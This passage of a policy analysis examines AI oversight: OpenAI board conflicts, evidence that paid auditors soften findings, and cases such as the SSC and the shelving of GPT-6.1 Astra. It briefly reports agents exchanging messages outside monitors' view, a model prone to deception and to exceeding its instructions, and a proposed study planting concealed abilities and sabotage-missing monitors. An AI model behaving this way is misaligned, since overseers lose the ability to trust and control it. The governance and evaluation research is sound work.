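Altman fails both standards, and OpenAI does not call him independent, but he is still the clearest example of one person serving both the overseer and the company. Stokel-Walker points out that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman also sits on the board whose committee can overrule that decision.

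Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. But a document that Musk's lawyer showed in court in May 2026 listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. He also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

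OpenAI's answer is that Altman recuses himself. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI signed a 2024 agreement with Helion for future energy, and that he did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. It evidently did not cover suggesting the partnership, since Altman had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He chaired Helion's board while spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, and left the board only in March 2026, as the companies explored a larger deal. He also asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion when it was running short of cash, according to *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*.

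A $200 million deal with Reddit followed a similar pattern. Altman negotiated it while he held a large stake in Reddit, and the board kept final approval. He called this a "standard corporate recusal" and said the board had wanted him involved because he knew the most about the dispute behind the deal. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supported his account, testifying that Altman had stepped in to "bring down the temperature" when the talks were heading towards a lawsuit, as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports.

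Neither deal looks scandalous on this evidence. OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, and a board may reasonably want its best-informed executive in a difficult negotiation. But stepping aside only for the approval is far less than the total abstention that *Weinberger* describes, because someone has already chosen the supplier and shaped the terms by the time a board votes.

Recusal also works much better for contracts than for oversight. Altman can leave the room while the board discusses Helion. But a decision to slow a large training run also reduces OpenAI's need for electricity and chips, and a director who has invested in its suppliers could not recuse himself from every such decision and still do his job.

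### Cerebras

The contract with the chipmaker Cerebras involves more of OpenAI's leaders. Cerebras names Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo among its investors. *OpenAI Report Card* dates the contract to about two months after the restructuring agreements, and Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) puts its value at $20 billion, about forty times Cerebras's revenue for the previous year.

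Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. At the IPO price, it was worth about $16 million and Brockman's about $14 million, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. The OpenAI contract probably explains part of that rise. But Delaware courts ask whether an interest is large enough to matter to the particular person, and $16 million is about 0.4% of Altman's wealth, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. His Helion stake makes up more than 40%. OpenAI also stood to gain from the Cerebras deal, since the terms could give it up to 10% of the chipmaker.

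D'Angelo's interest is harder to judge because the size of his stake is not public. It may matter more, though, because he joined the SSC when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 and stayed on after its reorganisation that September. A committee member with money in a chip supplier has a small personal reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

In late May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to investigate the contract as self-dealing, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which lets a charity's board protect such a deal by approving it with full knowledge of the director's interest and without his vote, after finding that the terms are fair and that no better deal was reasonably available. The section may not apply here, because OpenAI's nonprofit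 is a Delaware corporation and the business is the one buying the chips, but it is still a good description of what the minutes should contain.

### Directors whose companies do business with OpenAI

Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots with OpenAI's models. When Sierra launched publicly in February 2024, he promised to recuse himself from OpenAI decisions wherever the two companies might overlap, as Robison (2024) reported. This promise is broad for a chairman, because almost any decision about OpenAI's models, prices or business products could affect Sierra.

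Whether Taylor would pass the exchanges' rules may depend on which exchange OpenAI chose. Sierra's annual revenue passed $100 million in late 2025, so the New York Stock Exchange's limit on its payments to OpenAI would be about $2 million. A company whose product runs on OpenAI's models could easily spend more. Nasdaq would compare the same payments with OpenAI's revenue, about $13 billion in 2025, so its limit would be roughly $650 million. D'Angelo is in the same position because he runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer.

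The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 would pass more comfortably. David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY, and both firms are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. BNY's revenue is around $20 billion a year, so it could pay OpenAI almost $400 million annually before Vince failed the New York test. A Delaware judge might look more closely, but being a customer seems a fairly weak reason to favour hasty releases, since a bank has a lot to lose from a model that breaks into other companies' systems.

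Not For Private Gain also counts Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. That makes six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on the Group's nine-member board. The agreements require a majority of that board, at least five directors, to be independent. Only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman have no listed ties, so at least two of the other outside directors must also count as independent. Vélez and Vince probably do, which would make the Group narrowly compliant even under a fairly strict reading.

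Other critics look at who chose the directors. A coalition statement published by the Economic Security Project in May 2026 cited Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives and questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. Taylor joined as part of the settlement that brought Altman back in November 2023. Being chosen by an interested party carries little weight on its own under Delaware law, because someone has to choose every director. *Marchand* suggests that gratitude matters more when a person owes someone a whole career, but Taylor had already been co-chief executive of Salesforce before he joined OpenAI.

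### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter and Christiano are only observers on the Group's board, so they do not owe the Group a director's duties. Neither is on Not For Private Gain's list, which predates Christiano's appointment.

Christiano is the more interesting test because he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021. The exchanges' three-year limit on past employment no longer affects him, but Delaware's inquiry has no time limit, and a judge might ask about former colleagues and any equity he kept. Neither he nor the OpenAI Foundation addressed equity when the foundation announced his appointment.

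Christiano's published views, however, give him a strong reason to want the SSC to work. When he joined, he estimated a 4% chance that humanity would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within the next year, and a 15% chance within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the committee's other members, the board and the company's leaders were taking the problem seriously, which is a generous early judgement of people he may have to overrule.

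He has kept a job as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government body that evaluates AI models. To manage the conflict, he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is much wider than Altman's recusals because it covers whole subjects from the start. It also means the government loses one of its best-qualified people for the work CAISI does.

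| Director | Main documented tie | Exchange rules | Delaware's broader inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI Group; over $2 billion in companies that deal with it | Fails | Fails |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra | May fail in New York; probably passes at Nasdaq | Doubtful on models, prices and business products |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora; invested in Cerebras | May fail in New York; probably passes at Nasdaq | Doubtful on chips and computing power |
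| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a data-centre fund | Probably passes | Doubtful on data centres |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince | Run customers of OpenAI | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | None listed | Probably pass | Probably pass, except on deals between the two bodies |
| Zico Kolter | None listed; Foundation board only | Probably passes | Probably passes |
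| Paul Christiano | OpenAI employee until 2021; Foundation board only | Probably passes | Probably passes, depending on any equity he kept |

### The records that would settle it

Most of the doubtful entries depend on documents that OpenAI already has or could easily produce. Not For Private Gain has asked it to name the directors it considers independent, explain the standard it uses, and list the members of the Group's audit, pay and nominating committees, which are supposed to consist only of independent directors. If the Group sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose some of this. Listed companies must identify their independent directors and describe the kinds of dealings the board considered when judging independence, and their prospectuses must disclose significant transactions with insiders. Those rules would apply to the Group but not to the Foundation, whose independence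 matters more for oversight.

Records of recusals would reveal more. A useful record would show when a director stepped aside and who proposed, negotiated and voted on the deal. The House Oversight Committee asked Altman in May 2026 for documents on how OpenAI handles conflicts, so Congress may see some of these records before the public does. Ellen Aprill's complaint to Stokel-Walker about judging companies' governance still applies for now: "they're not required to make very much public."

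The Foundation also needs a lawyer of its own. OpenAI has said that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers for the restructuring and approved the terms unanimously, but it has not said whether the nonprofit has separate lawyers now. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation could tell the shared directors when their two duties conflict and prepare Kolter and Christiano to decide in their place. Minutes showing that shared directors had then made the Group accept terms it disliked would be much better evidence of their independence than any list of their investments.

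## Whether being paid by the company changes an overseer's judgement

A director who has invested in one of a company's suppliers can stay out of decisions about that supplier, but an overseer funded by the company's fees cannot avoid its conflict of interest this way, because everything it decides affects whoever pays it. Among AI evaluators, Apollo Research charges the companies it tests, while METR refuses payment. Nobody appears to have measured how this difference affects their findings. But companies have for decades paid the pollution auditors, drug researchers and credit-rating agencies that assess them, and economists have studied the results.

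### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence is a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator.

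The rules included respectable safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid them, on average, about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

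The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
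- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

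Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that Duflo helped found, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations, so a truthful report gave other plants little reason to clean up. Honest AI evaluations could also have little effect on companies if nobody acts on the findings.

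The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant that chose its own auditor could still look for a lenient one, even if the auditor were paid a flat fee from a pool. The pollution that auditors reported jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect.

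The 80% figure is a poor forecast for AI. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. This probably makes a report on a model easier to slant and the slanting harder to catch. On the other hand, Gujarat's auditors competed on price in an obscure market, while an AI evaluator caught falsifying a report would be known for it around the world.

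### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

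Poor methods, as reviewers usually measure them, did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Comparing the same pairs addresses the possibility that companies simply pay for trials of better drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

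Most of that gap came from unfavourable trials that nobody published. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

A review of animal research on statins suggests that funding can affect researchers' conclusions more than it affects their measurements. According to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies, even though the independent studies measured larger benefits. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

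The drug evidence applies best to tests that an AI company runs or commissions itself and whose results it can decide not to publish. It applies less well to evaluators with a contractual right to publish, although they still depend on the company for much of their information.

### Bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies are more like AI evaluators than Gujarat's auditors are. A few well-known firms sell judgements about complicated things, often to the organisations they are judging. The two largest American agencies changed who paid them at different times, which created a natural experiment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

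*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered an issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

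S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. This fits a conflict of interest better than the other possible explanation, that issuers were now telling S&P more. *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) similarly found that municipal issuers in Texas that paid higher fees than expected got better ratings, even after allowing for credit risk and the complexity of the bond.

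Other researchers think the agencies' concern for their reputations limits the damage. Penn State Smeal's *Does Reputation Matter to Rating Agencies?* reports that ratings were more accurate and timely for higher-risk companies, though one of the researchers, Bonsall, accepts that misrating is still possible. Concern for reputation should prevent mistakes best where they soon come to light, as they do when a risky company defaults, but a mistake about an AI model may stay hidden for years.

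The effect on ratings was much smaller than the one in Gujarat, but it matters for laws such as Illinois's, which allow a fixed audit fee. An issuer that dislikes its rating can take its next bond to another agency, so the agency has a reason to please the issuer even when the fee is fixed.

### How the influence works

The simplest way that pay can change an overseer's judgement is by making the overseer afraid of losing the contract. Evaluators that take no money, such as METR, can still lose access, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think assessors may soften their findings to avoid that. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

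An auditor in Gujarat could win business by becoming known as lenient. But letting a company choose its evaluator can bias the results even if payment doesn't change any evaluator's judgement. The company can pick, from several honest evaluators, the one whose methods are least likely to find its particular problem.

Developers largely decide what outsiders test, who tests it and what the public sees (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Even an overseer with ample funding of its own can reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows it the wrong evidence.

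**Future jobs.** The hope of a job at the company can influence an evaluator's judgement, much as a fee can. This hope appears in no contract, and it can affect many people who never receive an offer. None of the studies above measured this effect, so the case for worrying about it rests mostly on common sense.

### What each remedy removes

Industry funding seems to matter less than whether a company can choose, dismiss or cut the funding of its own overseer. When Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015, plants paid a fixed fee for their audits and software chose the auditors. Neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials had any say in who audited whom.

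| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | The company's power to withhold pay | Its control of access, and a new conflict if the endowment consists of the company's shares |
| Levy on the whole industry, paid into a pool | The link between one company's money and its own evaluator | The company's choice of evaluator, unless the pool also assigns them |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Pressure on whoever does the assigning |
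| Fixed term of several years | Dismissal after a harsh report | Hope of renewal, unless the term is final |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | Quick moves between evaluator and company | Longer-term ambitions and friendships |
| Back-checks by a second team | The low risk of being caught | Questions on which honest experts disagree |
| Public registration of tests in advance | Quiet burial of bad results | The company's influence over what to test |

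Meta's irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board is close to an endowment, except that it needs topping up. The OpenAI Foundation shows the weakness of endowing an overseer with the company's own shares, since almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI.

American rules for financial auditors rely mainly on the milder remedies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. The partner in charge of a company's audit must hand the role to someone else after five years. If someone who worked on a company's last audit becomes its finance chief, the audit firm must generally wait a year before auditing that company again. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms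 regularly, but Congress did not require it.

A listed company still chooses and pays its auditor, although a committee of independent directors makes the choice. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues go further for AI, recommending disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. They also discuss levies, pools run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend a single way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Their caution is fair for insurers and levies, but Gujarat's results seem good enough to justify trying assigned auditors now.

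Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates without making taxpayers cover the cost, and they consider how a fund could collect and distribute the money. Some of them work for evaluation organisations that such a fund might pay, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

Recent state laws have mostly dealt with evaluators' qualifications instead. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use them, and the law, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, does not assign evaluators to companies. Connecticut's pilot programme is a little closer to Gujarat's system because the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems.

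Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions of Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to assessing frontier AI together had only a few hundred full-time staff. A simple lottery might send a biologist to inspect a system for monitoring AI agents, so each specialty would need its own pool, and some would be tiny.

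### What distance costs

The main argument against separating evaluators from companies is that outsiders get less information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that trustworthy assessment benefits from evaluators having no commercial or contractual ties to developers, but that evaluators need the developers' permission and access to their models. In finance, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* similarly argues for charging issuers because a contract should help a rating agency obtain information that is not public.

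The argument is strong in the case of AI, because tests of a model alone miss so much, and even on-site access may not be enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

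But evaluators' need for access doesn't mean the company has to choose or pay them. American nuclear inspectors work inside power stations, and their agency recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, yet no operator can replace an inspector it finds too strict. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also suggests that more data or computing power may make important audits possible even where companies refuse to open up their models.

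Working closely with a company may still create loyalties unrelated to pay. Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors did change their reports when their incentives changed, which counts against the strongest version of that claim, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant. Apollo's team will be inside OpenAI for four months. That is long enough to make friends and pick up the company's way of thinking, and having someone else pay the team would not undo that.

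Short assignments would limit such loyalties but waste expertise, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where learning about a client takes a lot of work. For AI, a non-renewable term of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

### A study of AI evaluators

A good test would copy the Gujarat design but plant flaws in advance, so that the researchers knew the right answers. Several companies would provide copies of their models and monitoring systems, and a neutral team would add hidden flaws, for example by training a model to conceal a dangerous ability or making a monitor miss certain kinds of sabotage. The researchers would then randomly decide which evaluator examined each system and whether the company or a central pool hired and paid that evaluator. Each evaluator should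 work under both arrangements, as some of Gujarat's audit firms did, so that differences in skill would not distort the result.

The main measure would be the share of planted flaws that reached the published report. Evaluators would also give the neutral team their first drafts before the company saw them. If company-paid evaluators found as many flaws as the others but published fewer, they were probably softening their reports. If they found fewer, they may have been looking less hard. To separate the effect of payment from that of selection, in a third group the company would choose the evaluator but the pool would pay.

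In Gujarat, the share of false readings fell from 29% to about 5%. If company payment had as large an effect on AI evaluators, about 40 planted flaws in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect a third that size would take about 500. The real numbers would be higher, because flaws in the same system are not independent. That is a lot of work for a small field, but companies could use the same exercise to find weaknesses in their own monitoring.

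Illinois's mandatory audits, which begin in 2028, could provide weaker evidence. If developers often changed auditors after a critical report, and the new auditors were usually less critical, this would suggest that companies were choosing auditors for leniency. To check this, the state would need to keep the full reports, because the summaries that developers must publish may leave out the criticisms that led to the change.

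## Whether overseers use their powers when it is costly

A better way of paying an overseer helps only if the overseer then uses its powers. Even one with secure funding and no ties to the company may decide that a dispute isn't worth it, particularly if its members could lose their seats or the company could lose billions. The best evidence is what overseers of AI companies have done when acting risked such losses. There are only a few such cases, and the companies hold most of the records.

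### Google DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's case is unusual because a subsidiary tried to restrain its owner. Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Facebook was also interested, so the founders could set conditions. According to press reports, Google agreed to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance.

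Google never named the ethics board's members, and there is no public record of any decision the board made. The founders could have refused to sell without a stronger guarantee, but they lost that option once they sold their shares.

A second body had a more visible record. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers for its health business, which worked with British hospitals. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records, and Britain's data protection regulator found in 2017 that the trust had broken the law by doing so. The panel could question staff, commission its own audits and publish what it found. In its second annual report, in June 2018, the panel pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its links to Alphabet.

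That November, Google announced that it would move the team behind DeepMind's hospital app into a new division, Google Health. The panel ended without Google having to dismiss the reviewers, because the reorganisation removed the business they reviewed. There is no sign that Google was punishing them for their criticism.

DeepMind's founders, meanwhile, wanted a separate legal structure for the whole laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years. One of their ideas was a legal form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The talks ended that spring without an agreement. Google owned all the shares and covered DeepMind's losses, and in 2019 it had written off about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt. DeepMind had no legal right to insist on a separate structure, and its founders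 apparently never threatened to leave and take their researchers with them, which was probably their only strong leverage.

The promise about military work fared little better. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2026 it signed a deal with the Pentagon, "blindsiding and enraging some employees", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one researcher describes having campaigned inside the company against any military deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

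DeepMind did keep its London base, its leaders and much of its research agenda. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI laboratory into DeepMind and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of both. This also suited Google. A wholly owned subsidiary can keep whatever its owner lets it keep, but only someone outside the corporate group can enforce a limit on the owner. The founders might have secured such a limit in 2014 by giving an independent body a special share or a contract it could enforce in court.

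### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power that DeepMind lacked. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

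Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, which no court had overturned, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat.

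Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* concludes that the episode made explicit OpenAI's status as a "Microsoft satellite" since Microsoft's first investment in 2019. That overstates Microsoft's role, since its offer would have meant little if the staff had wanted to stay. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* more convincingly names both Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force". It suggests that OpenAI may already have been undergoing "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal limits.

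The directors could reach a judgement that the company disliked. The three outsiders held no OpenAI shares, which fits the view that overseers without a financial stake are freer to act. But the board couldn't make its decision last. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, who could resign, and the board gave them almost no explanation. It also went through two interim chief executives in three days. The board might have held out longer if it had published a detailed account of its reasons and chosen a successor whom the staff respected, although the pending share sale would still have been a strong incentive to bring Altman back.

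The case is also an imperfect test of whether an overseer would stop a dangerous product. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Trust and safety are hard to separate completely, because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive says will also struggle to judge whether the company's products are safe.

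Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen list his return among the upheavals caused by combining a nonprofit and a for-profit business. Every director appointed since then has known what happened to the people who dismissed him. Employees can still leave, so a future board that removed a popular chief executive would face much the same risk of a mass resignation. Delaying a single model is a smaller step and much less likely to cause one.

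### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has taken that smaller step. Zico Kolter testified under oath that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, which is better evidence than a company announcement. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, which would be an achievement after 2023, or that the delays did little harm to the company. It would help to know whether a competitor released a model in the meantime.

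The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much harder test. Not For Private Gain describes several warnings inside OpenAI beforehand. In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while." The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. A committee responsible for safety practices would have wanted to hear about any of these. It is still not known whether the committee did, or what part it played in the decisions to continue the evaluations in June and resume them in July.

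The committee is easier to judge on what came afterwards, because its members certainly knew from late July that something had gone badly wrong. On 18 August OpenAI announced that many tasks involving its forthcoming model, Astra, would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. On 26 August it published its technical report on the attack. Two days later it restarted its largest training run, and on 1 September it said it planned to release Astra soon. By then OpenAI had classed the model as having critical cyber capabilities but had not yet updated its Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for that level.

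The restart was clearly a safety decision, and delaying it was expensive, so it is the sort of decision the committee exists for. If the SSC examined and approved the new safeguards, a statement of its reasons would be the most useful document OpenAI could release about its oversight. If OpenAI's managers restarted the run without asking the committee, the approval right in the restructuring agreements covers less than it appears to.

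OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack. This is a normal task for a board committee, but a thorough investigation would have to cover whether the committee should have prevented the attack, so its members would be supervising a review of their own conduct. Paul Christiano, who joined only in September, is the one member without this conflict, though his wife was a lead outside investigator.

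### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

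This is probably the most expensive safety decision OpenAI is known to have made about a single model, but the SSC has no documented role in it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral". He credited OpenAI for it but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

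Jain's team may have stopped the model before it reached the SSC. The SSC may have objected privately and let the managers announce the result. Or the managers may have expected the SSC to refuse and decided not to ask. The SSC would deserve some credit in the last two cases and none in the first, but counting only formal vetoes would miss this difference.

### California's attorney general

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has gone further against OpenAI than any other overseer. His office opened an investigation in September 2026 and had served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued over the Hugging Face hack. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of deficient safety procedures, misleading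 statements and "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". Bonta called the hack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

Bonta had accepted OpenAI's restructuring only a year earlier, so the lawsuit is good evidence that negotiating a settlement did not make him reluctant to act. He also has advantages that the SSC lacks. OpenAI cannot remove him, its employees cannot threaten to resign from his office, and voters may reward him for taking on a powerful company. Fifteen other states risked less by joining in. A coalition of that size has demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney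 General's Office.

However, the published accounts describe a case about deceiving and endangering the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) takes its headline from the nuisance claim. A state could bring these claims against any company, whatever its structure. So Bonta has used his general powers, and the special promises he obtained in 2025 remain untested. The lawsuit could still reveal a lot about those promises, because his lawyers can demand internal documents, which may show what OpenAI told the SSC and when.

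A private lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as well as five AI companies' businesses. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, refers to OpenAI Group and the Foundation, its overseer, collectively as "OpenAI". One of the lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's review of the restructuring, which urged the Foundation to supervise the business more actively.

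Naming the Foundation as a defendant could affect its incentives even if the claim fails. Overseers usually face worse consequences for intervening than for staying quiet, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. The risk of being sued for doing nothing would reduce that imbalance. But it could also lead a careful lawyer to advise the Foundation to limit its involvement in safety decisions, so that a court would be less likely to hold it responsible for them.

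### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has one main power, to elect directors, and it was slow to use it. Time reported in May 2024 that the trust would be able to fill two of the board's five seats that July and three, a majority, in November. According to Anthropic's announcements, the trust elected Jay Kreps in May 2024, Reed Hastings a year later, Chris Liddell in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. Its directors therefore became a majority about 17 months after it was entitled to one. They lost that majority the next month, when Kreps left the board, and his seat was still empty in early October.

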